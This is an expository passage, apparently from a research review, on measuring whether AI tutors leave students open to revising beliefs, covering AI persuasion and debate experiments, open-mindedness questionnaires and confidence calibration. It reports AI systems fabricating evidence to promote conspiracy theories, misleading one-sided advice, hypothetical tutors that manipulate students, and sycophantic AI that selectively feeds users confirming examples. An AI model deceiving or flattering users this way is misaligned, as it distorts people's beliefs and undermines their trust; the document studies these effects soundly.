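How a student rates the evidence helps explain why her belief hasn't moved. If she calls the phone trial strong evidence and stays at 80, she has separated her belief from the evidence, which is the problem that worried Siegel. If she calls it weak and stays at 80, she is at least consistent, but her tutor may have taught her to dismiss it. Pilot ratings from people who never took the lesson can help show whether this happened. Suppose they rate the trial at 7 out of 9, the open tutor's students at 6.5 and the closing tutor's students at 4. The closing tutor's students are then probably the ones who have changed how they judge evidence.

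### Correcting conspiracy beliefs that an AI had induced

The closest existing experiments to this procedure are in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), first posted as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The researchers asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept those who rated it between 25 and 75. An AI with permission to invent evidence then argued for or against the theory. People who had heard the case for the theory next read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the first AI's false claims.

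| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
| Participants, including those who heard the case against | 1,092 | 814 |
| Rise in belief after the case for the theory | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |

The figures don't add up exactly because the first rise is adjusted for differences in starting belief. When the AI argued against the theory, it was about as effective, lowering belief by 12.1 points in Study 1 and 12.9 in Study 2.

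Costello and colleagues conclude that people can be talked out of conspiracy beliefs that an AI has induced, and their results support this for beliefs a few minutes old. The correction was much easier to accept than a challenge two weeks after a lesson would be. It came immediately, before people had time to repeat the belief to friends or connect it to their other beliefs. It also came from another AI, just after participants' trust in AI had risen by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, although the notice about fabricated information may have reversed some of that rise.

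Most importantly, the correction in the conspiracy experiments told participants that they had been deceived. Someone who learns that her evidence was fabricated should return to her starting belief even without a new argument. A student who reads about the phone trial has no such reason to discard what she learned earlier, so she has to weigh the trial against it. The experiments didn't test whether people could do that.

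One participant in Study 2 started out 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction. A Bayesian would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 to make the first change. Discarding that evidence would return the rating to 49, and reaching 10 would take new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1/9. The second AI did offer new evidence, explaining that the trails are condensation. The ratings are therefore consistent with an open-minded person who took fabricated evidence at face value and then responded sensibly to the truth, but they are equally consistent with someone who agrees with whoever spoke last.

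Study 4 does not seem to rule out this second explanation. It used four newer models with 1,272 people, and everyone received the correction, including those who had heard the case against their theory. The correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations but preserved the effect of the others, so a second conversation did not always move people back towards their earlier belief. But the second AI was meant to rebut false claims, not to argue for the theory. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories in these experiments as false, so an accurate AI could say little in their favour. People who had heard the case against their theory would probably have stayed sceptical even if they believed everything the second AI wrote.

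Another of their analyses gives more reason to suspect credulity. Across all four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued. Participants in Study 1 also rated arguments for the theories slightly higher than arguments against them (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5), although 26.5% of the claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. When Costello and colleagues told the AI in Study 3 to use only accurate information, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Experts who vet the challenges for a trial of tutors should therefore judge what the whole article implies as well as check each sentence.

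### Why one challenge is not enough

A single correction leaves multiple possibilities open, and a second challenge of a different strength can distinguish them. The table shows four students who start at 80. The strong challenge has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1/10 and the weak one an LR of 2/3.

| Student | Rating after the strong challenge | Rating after the weak challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 29 | 73 |
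| Cautious but open (b = 0.6) | 50 | 76 |
| Closed-minded | 80 | 80 |
| Credulous | 40 | 40 |

If researchers used only the strong challenge, the credulous student, who responds as Maya did, would look more open than the cautious one. Researchers who used only the weak challenge could hardly tell the cautious student from the closed-minded one, because those two students' ratings differ by just 4 points.

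Both challenges matter for comparing tutors because a tutor could make students less closed-minded by making them more credulous. For example, if a tutor praised every change of mind, its students might change their minds in response to both the phone trial and the story about one school.

A similar test would have helped interpret the ratings of the participant who went from 49 to 99 to 10. Researchers could have added a plainly weak argument for the chemical trails, followed by another debriefing. An open-minded person should have stayed near 10, while someone who agrees with the last speaker would have risen again. One person's ratings vary a lot by chance, so the test is better for comparing groups than for labelling individuals.

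### Evidence from AI debates

Trials of AI debate better show how selectively people update their beliefs, because the researchers know the right answers and have an AI argue for wrong ones too. In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses one. Researchers developed debate to help people supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do, and usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong.

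In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged claims about the disease as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The table covers the 448 sessions in which a single AI gave one-sided advice.

| First answer | Answer the AI argued for | Sessions | Share that switched answers |
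|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |
| Right | Right | 135 | 10.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

People were more likely to switch when the AI was right, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But bad advice still overturned half of their right answers. In the last two rows, some people switched even when the AI agreed with them, so the advice didn't cause every switch in the first two rows.

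The sceptics were more selective about which advice they followed than the people with mainstream views. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they changed it 72% of the time if the AI was right and 39% if it was wrong, compared with 78% and 61% for the mainstream group. Each figure comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people with unorthodox beliefs are more closed-minded than others.

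Debate improved accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while one-sided advice barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). Debate's clearest benefit was that it misled fewer people. Among correct answers given with low confidence, 11.8% became wrong after a debate, compared with 40.7% after one-sided advice. Among those given with high confidence, the figures were 13.1% and 26.7%. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often wrong answers became right. An open tutor should aim for the same effect, making people harder to mislead without making them detectably harder to correct.

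In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. People chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. Of the 92 who read a debate on the same question, 20.7% went from wrong to right and 4.4% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 80 who questioned one AI, 20.0% went from wrong to right and 22.5% from right to wrong, but their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73.

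Part of the gain from debate may be regression to the mean, because the debate readers started below the 50% expected from guessing. The conditions also differed in format as well as number of sides, since one group read a finished transcript while the other had a conversation.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. For example, someone might read about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. Before the debate, 50.6% answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the second correctly. The interval around 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so participants may have been guessing. Carro and colleagues see a sign of transfer because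 final accuracy was almost the same whether or not the question changed. But the interval for that comparison extends more than 13 points in both directions, which is too wide to show that the benefit transferred in full.

A trial of tutors could use the same idea. A student who lowers her rating of the phone claim after reading the article about the 240 schools should also expect less from a ban at her old school. If she lowers only that rating, she may be trying to please the researchers or may not have thought through what the evidence implies.

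The debate results also suggest that the main challenge should be one-sided. An article that set out both sides would give the closing tutor's students the help that their tutor had withheld, and the difference between the groups might disappear. Researchers could show everyone a full debate afterwards and take one more rating. If the closing tutor's students then caught up, they were probably able and willing to revise the belief but needed help comparing the two cases.

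### When resisting makes people surer

Challenging a belief to measure how open it is to revision can make the person more certain of it. In 2002, Tormala and Petty published experiments in which students read a proposal for a new compulsory exam and tried to argue against it. Some believed they were reading the strongest arguments the university could find, and others believed they were reading weak ones, but both groups read the same text. Neither group's average opinion moved. Certainty averaged 6.2 among students who thought they had resisted strong arguments, 4.3 among those who thought the arguments were weak, and 5.1 in a control group that read something unrelated. Only the first group's difference from the control group was statistically clear.

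*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014) explains the pattern by the conclusions people draw from their own resistance. Someone who believes she has resisted the best case against her view infers that she must be right, whereas resisting a poor case gives her little reason to think so. The inference is reasonable if the case really was the best one. But a weak argument presented as the best can make her surer than she should be, and a closing tutor could exploit this by telling her that weak objections are the best critics have.

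The extra certainty can also affect later tests. In another of their experiments, students read a second message, with new arguments for the exam, about 15 minutes after the first. Those who had resisted the supposedly strong first message barely changed their views, while the others shifted towards the proposal. William McGuire's older inoculation theory similarly holds that resisting an easy attack helps people resist the next one. If researchers challenge a belief on day 15 and again three months later, the second result may therefore reflect the first challenge as much as the tutor's effect.

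Resisting a challenge can also make people less certain. Tormala and Petty told some students that a computer had found their counterarguments weak, regardless of what they had written. These students kept their opinions but became less sure of them. Two students who both stay at 80 after the article about phones may therefore have responded differently, one becoming more sure and the other less. To detect this, researchers should ask how sure students are of each rating, before and after the challenge.

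*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) examines when people's certainty depends on how strong an attack on their view seems. In the first experiment, 241 students received a message against their own view, labelled as strong or weak, and wrote down their thoughts in response. They were then given false feedback that these thoughts either refuted the message or merely supported their own opinion. Among students told they had refuted the message, certainty on a nine-point scale averaged 7.0 if it was labelled strong and 6.1 if it was labelled weak. The label made no difference to the certainty of students told they had merely supported their own opinion. A second experiment with 287 students found the same pattern.

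The side effect may differ between the two tutors. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* reports three experiments in which greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion but mixed attitudes less resistant. If the open tutor's students have more mixed views because they heard both sides, a first challenge that makes everyone surer could widen the gap in resistance between the groups at the next challenge. The experiments mostly concerned policy opinions, so the effect on factual beliefs may differ.

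Researchers can limit the problem by challenging each belief only once and using a separate group of students for a challenge at three months. They should introduce the article without calling it strong or weak, and give no feedback on students' replies. They can also make it harder for students to notice that they have held firm by asking them to rate the phone claim among other claims, without showing their earlier answers. The extra participants who read no evidence let researchers measure how much certainty changes on its own.

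### Whether students look for the other side

So far, the researcher has shown students the counter-evidence. Outside a trial, a closed-minded person may avoid it altogether, and a choice task can measure this avoidance. After the delayed rating on day 15, but before the challenge, students see six headlines: two in favour of phone bans, two against and two about something else. They pick one article to read at the end of the session, after the final rating, so its contents can't affect their response to the challenge. Researchers should randomise the order of the headlines and use pilot readers to check that all six are about equally interesting.

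If students picked at random, a third would choose an article against phone bans. Suppose 40 of the open tutor's 100 students choose one, and 20 of the closing tutor's 100 do. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 32. Seeing the headlines might remind students that the claim is disputed, so half of each group should do the task after the challenge instead of before it.

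A task like this can reveal effects that belief ratings miss. In Study 4 of the conspiracy experiments, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. With three of the four models, hearing the case for a theory raised average belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points, and for each model that increase could have been due to chance. When the AI argued against a theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points.

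People can choose an opposing article without being open to changing their minds. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* notes that people who are certain of their view may approach opposing material because they expect to defeat it. In the second experiment on resistance strategies, students who thought they had refuted strong arguments were more certain of their view and scored higher on a measure of willingness to act on it, which included discussing it with an opponent. Callan and Arena's indoctrinated person, who studies the evidence to expose other people's errors, would also choose the opposing article.

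Avoiding the article can also be reasonable. The open tutor has already explained the case against phone bans, so its students may have less to learn from another article and prefer to read about something new. The closing tutor's students may be curious about objections they have never heard. To allow for this, the opposing headlines should describe evidence that neither lesson covered. Researchers could also ask students why they made their choice, and have them rate their belief again after reading the article. A student who chose it to refute it will probably keep her belief even if the article is strong.

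## Questionnaires on open-minded thinking and intellectual humility

A questionnaire about open-mindedness takes a few minutes and covers a person's beliefs in general. This makes it attractive to researchers comparing AI tutors, since a counter-evidence challenge takes weeks to prepare and tests one belief. The two main kinds of questionnaire measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT), a disposition to seek and fairly weigh reasons against one's own view, and intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Both rely on self-report, and a student who says she welcomes contrary evidence may still ignore it.

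### The AOT scales

The psychologist Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in 1985, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used questionnaire for it in 1997. As Stanovich and Toplak recount in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), the early versions combined new items with items borrowed from questionnaires on dogmatism and related traits. By 2007 the scale had 41 items, and some of the borrowed ones favoured one political side. For example, people lost points for looking to religious authorities on moral questions, but no item covered deference to secular ones. Stanovich and his colleagues cut the scale to 30 items in 2016 and to 13 in 2023.

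People rate each of the 13 items on a six-point scale from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (6), with no neutral option. One item is "A person should always consider new information", and another is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Researchers reverse the scoring of items like the second, so strong disagreement earns 6 points. Stanovich and Toplak estimate the questionnaire's reliability at .84, using Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest. Items can have a high alpha without measuring open-mindedness.

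Other researchers have used shorter scales. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) used seven items. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) used eight items about evidence, such as "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs" (reverse-scored), and reported an alpha of .87 in the first sample and .72 in the second. Baron's current version, which UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* reproduces, has 11 items, including "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong."

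Scores on these scales predict several other measures of belief and reasoning. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. In Stanovich's studies, the correlation between actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and superstitious thinking has mostly been between −.4 and −.6 with the more refined scales. The 30-item version also correlated with all 20 parts of a test of rational thinking, and with 17 of them after adjusting for cognitive ability. *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, a later study by Stanovich and Toplak, found that high scorers were less inclined to see hidden forces behind events and also less inclined to accept whatever the government claims, so they don't seem to be merely sceptical or merely trusting.

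Experiments by Haran and colleagues suggest that open-minded thinking improves accuracy by leading people to gather more information rather than use it better. In the first, 183 people saw dozens of objects flash onto a screen for four seconds and estimated which type was the most common. They could look again as often as they liked, and those with higher AOT scores looked more times and gave more accurate answers. In the second, 220 people did the same task, but the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight, and AOT scores no longer predicted accuracy.

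In a trial of tutors, AOT scores might therefore predict which students choose to read an article against phone bans better than they predict how much students change their views after everyone has read it. However, participants in these experiments had no earlier belief about the objects to defend. Haran and colleagues left whether AOT improves Bayesian updating to future research.

### The trouble with the word "belief"

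Several studies with short scales of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) found that religious people scored far lower than others, with correlations of around −.6 or −.7. This startled Stanovich and Toplak, whose longer scales had consistently given correlations between −.25 and −.40. They traced the difference to items about revising beliefs, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." These made up about a quarter of the 41-item scale but five of the seven items in one popular short form.

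The items don't specify a belief, so each person has to think of one. A secular person might think of her belief that one supermarket is better than another, and agree that she would revise it. A religious person might think of his faith in God. He would get a lower score than she would, even though the two could be equally open about supermarkets and equally stubborn about their deepest convictions. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they didn't think of this problem when they wrote the items, and suggest that they missed it because they are secular themselves.

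Pennycook and colleagues tested a remedy by randomly giving 539 Americans either the original eight items or a version that replaced "beliefs" with "opinions". The correlation with religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20, and the average score rose from 56.7 to 65.5 out of 100. Part of that rise may have come from a larger change to one item. The reverse-scored "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" became "It is possible for someone to convince me to change my mind", which is easier to answer in an open-minded way. Pennycook and colleagues also point out that people may be more willing to change an opinion, which can be a matter of taste, than a belief about facts.

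Random assignment would spread religious students evenly between two tutors, so the wording problem wouldn't by itself make one tutor look worse. But the lesson may affect which belief students think of. After an hour on dinosaurs, a student may take "your beliefs" to mean the asteroid theory, while one whose tutor kept raising larger questions about science may think of something else. Scores could then differ because students had different beliefs in mind. The 13-item scale replaces "belief" with "opinion" or "something I think", which helps with religion, but students still have to come up with their own example.

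Stanovich went further in *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (Quillette, 2021), concluding that the tendency to revise beliefs depends on the specific belief rather than being a general trait. If so, even a perfectly worded general questionnaire would reveal little about how open a student is to revising a particular belief her tutor taught her.

### Humility in general and about one topic

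Intellectual humility overlaps with AOT, but most AOT items describe how people should think, while humility items usually ask people to describe themselves. UBC Sauder describes Baron's scale as a test of beliefs about good thinking that "is not a measure of thinking itself". *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* (Baron and Streicher, 2021) likewise describes AOT questionnaires as measuring whether people endorse certain standards. Someone could sincerely endorse these standards while admitting on a humility scale that she rarely meets them.

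| What the questionnaire measures | Typical item |
|---|---|
| AOT | "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against conclusions they favor." |
| General intellectual humility | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." |
| Topic-specific intellectual humility | "I would change my view of phone bans if a good study contradicted it." |

The last item is an invented example. Rick Hoyle and colleagues published a method for measuring topic-specific humility in 2016, and researchers could write similar items for whatever the tutors taught.

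Topic-specific humility is the best of the three to measure after a single lesson, because the lesson could change how a student holds one belief without changing her general outlook. Mahjabin and Baten note that it responds more readily to circumstances than general humility does, and that neither a five-week philosophy course nor a week-long philosophy camp reliably raised general humility. Rudnev (2026) similarly argues that intellectual humility depends heavily on context but that researchers usually measure it as a fixed disposition.

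The items should measure whether people are willing to revise their beliefs, not whether they doubt them. Hare (1979) argues in *Open-Mindedness as a Feature of the Educated Outlook* that an open-minded person can be entirely confident. His example is David Hume, who wrote that he could not be more sure of one of his conclusions but was still willing to change it if he found a flaw. A student who has seen overwhelming evidence for the asteroid theory should disagree with "I am unsure what killed the dinosaurs", so an item like that would lower her score even though her judgement is good.

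### A Socratic dialogue that raised humility scores

Mahjabin and Baten's trial, the source of the retention ratio in the discussion of persistence, is the best evidence that an AI conversation can change general humility scores. A randomly chosen half of the 400 American participants talked with GPT-4.1 for 12 minutes about intellectual humility. The other half talked with it for the same length of time about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

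The humility conversation had three four-minute stages. In the first, participants recalled what intellectual humility involves and explained it in their own words. In the second, they applied it to scenarios and analysed their own responses. In the third, they invented or remembered situations where humility helps or its absence causes trouble, and justified their examples. The AI had instructions to be friendly and accepting, to keep each reply to 20 to 40 words, and to end it with one open question that built on what the participant had just written.

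Participants rated six statements about themselves from 1 to 7 before the conversation, immediately after it and 14 days later. The average score started near 5.9 in both groups.

| Change in average score since the start | Straight after | 14 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Humility conversation | +0.26 | +0.14 |
| Unrelated conversation | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Difference | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from about 0.11 to 0.27, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The effect did not detectably depend on political party or personality. The gap between the groups held for two weeks, but only because both groups' scores fell by a similar amount. People who had the humility conversation lost almost half of their initial rise.

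A difference of 0.19 on the average of six items is about one extra point in total, as if each person had moved from "agree" to "strongly agree" on one statement. Mahjabin and Baten report an effect size of 0.46, which sounds larger because people's scores normally change little (the standard deviation of the changes was about 0.4 points). Relative to the differences between people at the start (a standard deviation of 0.76), the effect was about 0.25.

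In the control group, scores before and after the chat had a correlation of .90. People kept almost the same ranking, although the group's average rose slightly. The correlation was lower, at .80, after the humility conversation because some people changed much more than others.

To find out how many individuals had changed by more than measurement error would explain, Mahjabin and Baten used the Reliable Change Index. It divides a person's change by the error expected in the difference between two scores:

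error = √2 × SD × √(1 − alpha) = 1.414 × 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.40

A change counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times this error, or about 0.78 points. By this standard, 14.5% of people improved after the humility conversation, compared with 4.5% of the control group. Reliable declines were rare in both groups, at 1.0% and 2.5%.

The conversation therefore produced a reliable improvement in roughly one extra person in ten. The true figure might be higher, because many people started too close to the top of the scale to show a reliable gain. The six items are rated in whole numbers, so a reliable gain requires at least five extra points in total. Anyone whose average started above about 6.2 couldn't gain that much before reaching the maximum of 7. If starting scores roughly followed a bell curve, that excluded about a third of the participants.

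### Did the conversation teach the answers?

The AI was instructed to teach three parts of humility: knowing that there is much one doesn't know, listening to people who disagree, and being ready to change one's mind when the evidence is strong. The questionnaire covers the same three parts. Participants in the humility conversations rated the item "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence" minutes after explaining to a friendly AI why people should do this, whereas the control group had discussed topics such as cats.

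Some participants may have become humbler, while others may have learned how a humble person would answer or wanted to be consistent with what they had just argued. The follow-up doesn't show which explanation is right, because participants could still remember after two weeks how a humble person would answer, and they were answering the same six items for the third time.

Mahjabin and Baten defend their questionnaire by pointing out that the items are indirect, that earlier research found little distortion from people wanting to look good, and that scores correlate with behaviour such as seeking information. This defence is reasonable for people who only fill in the questionnaire, but weaker for people who have just had a lesson on its contents, because the lesson could raise their scores without changing the behaviour that normally goes with high scores.

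Mahjabin and Baten's trial used a questionnaire instead of a behavioural task and did not measure belief revision. No participant rated a factual or political claim, read evidence against it and then rated it again. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge this limitation and that they did not establish effects on how people evaluate arguments or revise confidence. They think good behavioural tests are hard to build, because someone who is polite during a disagreement may be humble or may dislike conflict, and someone who looks up more information may be humble, curious or anxious.

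Pairing a strong challenge with a weak one would help show whether people are only being polite. Researchers could repeat the trial and add such a pair two weeks after the conversation, on topics that the AI never mentioned. If humility scores rose and people also responded more to strong evidence but not to weak evidence, the conversation would have made them more open. If only the scores rose, the conversation would probably have taught people what open-mindedness requires without getting them to practice it. If people responded more to both kinds of evidence, that would suggest they had become more credulous.

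Real improvement could also lower a score. Westbrook (2021), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, discusses the concern that people who lack humility may be unaware of it. An arrogant student might rate herself 6 before the lesson, learn from an open tutor how often she dismisses objections, and rate herself 5 afterwards. Her self-description, and possibly her thinking, would have become more accurate, but her score would have fallen.

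### Professed and practised openness

Hare warned in 1979 that a person who says any belief should give way to good counter-evidence may fall far short of this in practice. He was arguing that no particular belief guarantees an open mind, since people can be indoctrinated into beliefs of any kind. A tutor could likewise teach students the slogan that one should be open-minded, and they would agree with every item on an actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale without having learned to weigh objections.

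Research on myside bias supports Hare's warning. Myside bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already wants to believe. Avoiding it is central to Baron's idea of AOT, but Stanovich and Toplak conclude from their own and others' experiments that AOT scores do not predict who avoids it. In a 2003 experiment, people generated more arguments for their own side of an issue than for the other, and those with high AOT scores were as one-sided as the rest. In a 2016 study, liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. A later study did not replicate that pattern, but it also found no sign that high scorers disagreed less.

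Stanovich and Toplak call this "a very troubling finding". They suggest that AOT helps people set aside ordinary beliefs but not convictions, which are tied to their emotions and sense of self. If they are right, the scales should work better for the asteroid theory than for a claim that divides political parties. They also note that people who show strong myside bias on one issue often don't show it on another. They advise testing how someone treats evidence on a contested issue by presenting her with contrary evidence and observing her response.

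These experiments mostly tested how people produce and judge arguments. They did not calculate an update coefficient, b, so they don't prove that AOT scores are unrelated to it. Stanovich and Toplak also caution that myside bias, like other resistance to evidence, is sometimes rational. Other evidence is more favourable to questionnaires. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who score higher on intellectual humility are more sensitive to how strong a persuasive argument is, which is what a comparison of strong and weak challenges measures. *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight* (Prike, Holloway and Ecker, 2024) reports that humbler people were better at telling true information from false, and that this did not come from a general readiness to call things false.

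Credulity is harder to rule out for an individual. Someone who changes her mind whenever anyone objects could truthfully agree that opinions should always be revised in response to new information, and would get the top score on that item. Stanovich and Toplak accept that the highest possible score is not the ideal. They regard flexibility as good mainly because most people have too little of it, and warn that someone with too much could become unstable.

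### Using the questionnaires in a trial

One sensible use of AOT scores is as a baseline covariate, a measurement taken before the lesson that helps explain differences in the results. Some students are more open than others before they meet either tutor, and adjusting for this makes the effect of the tutors easier to see. If AOT scores correlate with the outcome at r, the adjustment reduces the number of people needed by a fraction r². With a correlation of .3, a trial that needed 784 people per tutor would need about 713, a modest reduction, but the questionnaire is easy to administer.

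Students should complete the questionnaire several days before the lesson. If they complete it just beforehand, agreeing that people ought to revise their opinions could make the students try harder to revise their own a few minutes later. As with belief ratings, researchers should not adjust for a score taken after the lesson, because the tutors may already have affected it.

A general questionnaire could also detect slow changes in students who keep the same tutor for months. A closing tutor, for example, might gradually teach its students that objections are a waste of time, whatever the subject. Researchers could give the questionnaire to both tutors' students and a control group at the start, after three months and after six. An effect half the size of the one Mahjabin and Baten found at two weeks would be about 0.2 standard deviations of the change scores, and detecting it would take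 roughly 392 people per group. The items should avoid the tutors' phrases, and neither tutor should teach open-mindedness as a topic, or the scores will have the same problem as those in the Socratic trial.

Even then, a questionnaire should never be the only measure of openness. A closing tutor could begin every lesson by praising people who follow the evidence, then claim that all such people accept the asteroid theory and only cranks reject it. Its students might leave with higher AOT scores than the open tutor's students, while believing that they were being open-minded by ignoring the case for volcanoes.

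## Measuring confidence and unaided judgement after AI-assisted learning

A student who agrees with every questionnaire item about following the evidence may still be far too sure of what she knows. Researchers can check this by asking how confident she is in each of her test answers and then marking them. Confidence matters for revision because people who are surer of a belief may give less weight to new evidence, as Chan and colleagues' experiment suggested.

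Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) explains that a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence in a set of answers gets about 70% of them right. An overconfident person gets fewer right, and an underconfident person gets more.

### Scoring ten answers by hand

Suppose Nadia has learned about dinosaurs from an AI tutor and now answers ten multiple-choice questions by herself. After each one, she estimates the chance that her answer is right.

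| Her confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |

Her average confidence is 78% and she got 60% right, so she is overconfident by 18 points.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Nadia's errors add up to 2.62, which gives a score of 0.262. A perfect score is 0, and rating every answer at 50% gives 0.25, so she did slightly worse than if she had rated them all at 50%. The Brier score also rewards honesty. If she thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, she can expect an error of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Researchers can therefore pay participants for low scores without encouraging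 them to exaggerate. But the score also improves when students know more, so researchers should report overconfidence alongside it.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which can be calculated without drawing the curve by comparing each right answer with each wrong one. Nadia has 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. She was more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs, equally confident in both in 6, and more confident in the wrong one in 6. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (12 + 3) ÷ 24 = 0.625. Chance would give 0.5, and 1 would mean that she was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

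If Nadia lowered all her ratings by 18 points, her average confidence would match her accuracy, but her AUC would still be 0.625. Her ratings would be no better at distinguishing her right answers from her wrong ones. A student with high sensitivity has a better idea of which of her beliefs to check first.

A ten-question test is an imprecise measure of one person's accuracy. Someone who gets 60% right in the long run will score 4 or less, or 8 or more, on about a third of such tests. Researchers should use more questions and compare groups of students.

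### Why the AI has to be absent

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they got 12.98 right but thought they had got 16.50 right. A large group who had tackled the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged about three fewer correct answers.

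The estimates hardly depended on how well people had done. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, while the highest-scoring group averaged 16 and guessed 17.7. Participants also thought the AI alone would solve about 16.5, almost exactly what they estimated for themselves, so they may have been judging the AI more than their own reasoning. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often just copied the question into the chat and accepted the answer. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, but people still overestimated their scores.

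Access to an AI can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which only 3% of people with access to wrong AI advice were willing to say they didn't know, compared with 44% of those without AI. Accuracy was 9% for people with the wrong advice and 27% for those without AI. Payment raised the share of people with AI advice who were willing to say they didn't know from 3% to 8%. A test of confidence should therefore include "I don't know" as an answer.

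These results describe people working with AI. To find out how an AI tutor has affected students, researchers have to test them without it. Koch recounts a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, in which access to a GPT-4 chatbot raised scores by 48% during maths practice. On a later exam without the chatbot, the same students scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did not notice the decline. Their confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to what they could do alone.

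### Examples drawn from the learner's own guess

An AI can raise a user's confidence without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to show. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a result about this. It models sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them, as a way of sampling evidence: the user states a hypothesis, and the AI replies with examples that the hypothesis would produce.

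In a hypothetical example, 100 learners want to know which of two rules, A or B, produces a series of coloured cards. Rule A produces 75% red cards and 25% blue, and rule B does the reverse. From what they have seen so far, they all think A is 60% likely. Each then names one rule to a chatbot. Batista and Griffiths assume that people name hypotheses in proportion to how likely they find them, so 60 learners name A and 40 name B.

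An unbiased chatbot would ignore what the learners said and deal cards from the real rule, so over many rounds everyone would converge on the truth. The sycophantic chatbot deals from whichever rule the learner named. Of the 60 who named A, 45 see a red card and 15 a blue one. Of the 40 who named B, 10 see red and 30 see blue. They all apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they wrongly assume the card came from the real rule. The 55 who saw red are now 82% sure of A, and the 45 who saw blue are 33% sure. The average is 0.55 × 82 + 0.45 × 33 = 60%, the same as at the start, whichever rule is true.

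The general proof is short. Write p(h) for the learners' belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d) for the share of learners who receive an example d. Adding up over all possible examples:

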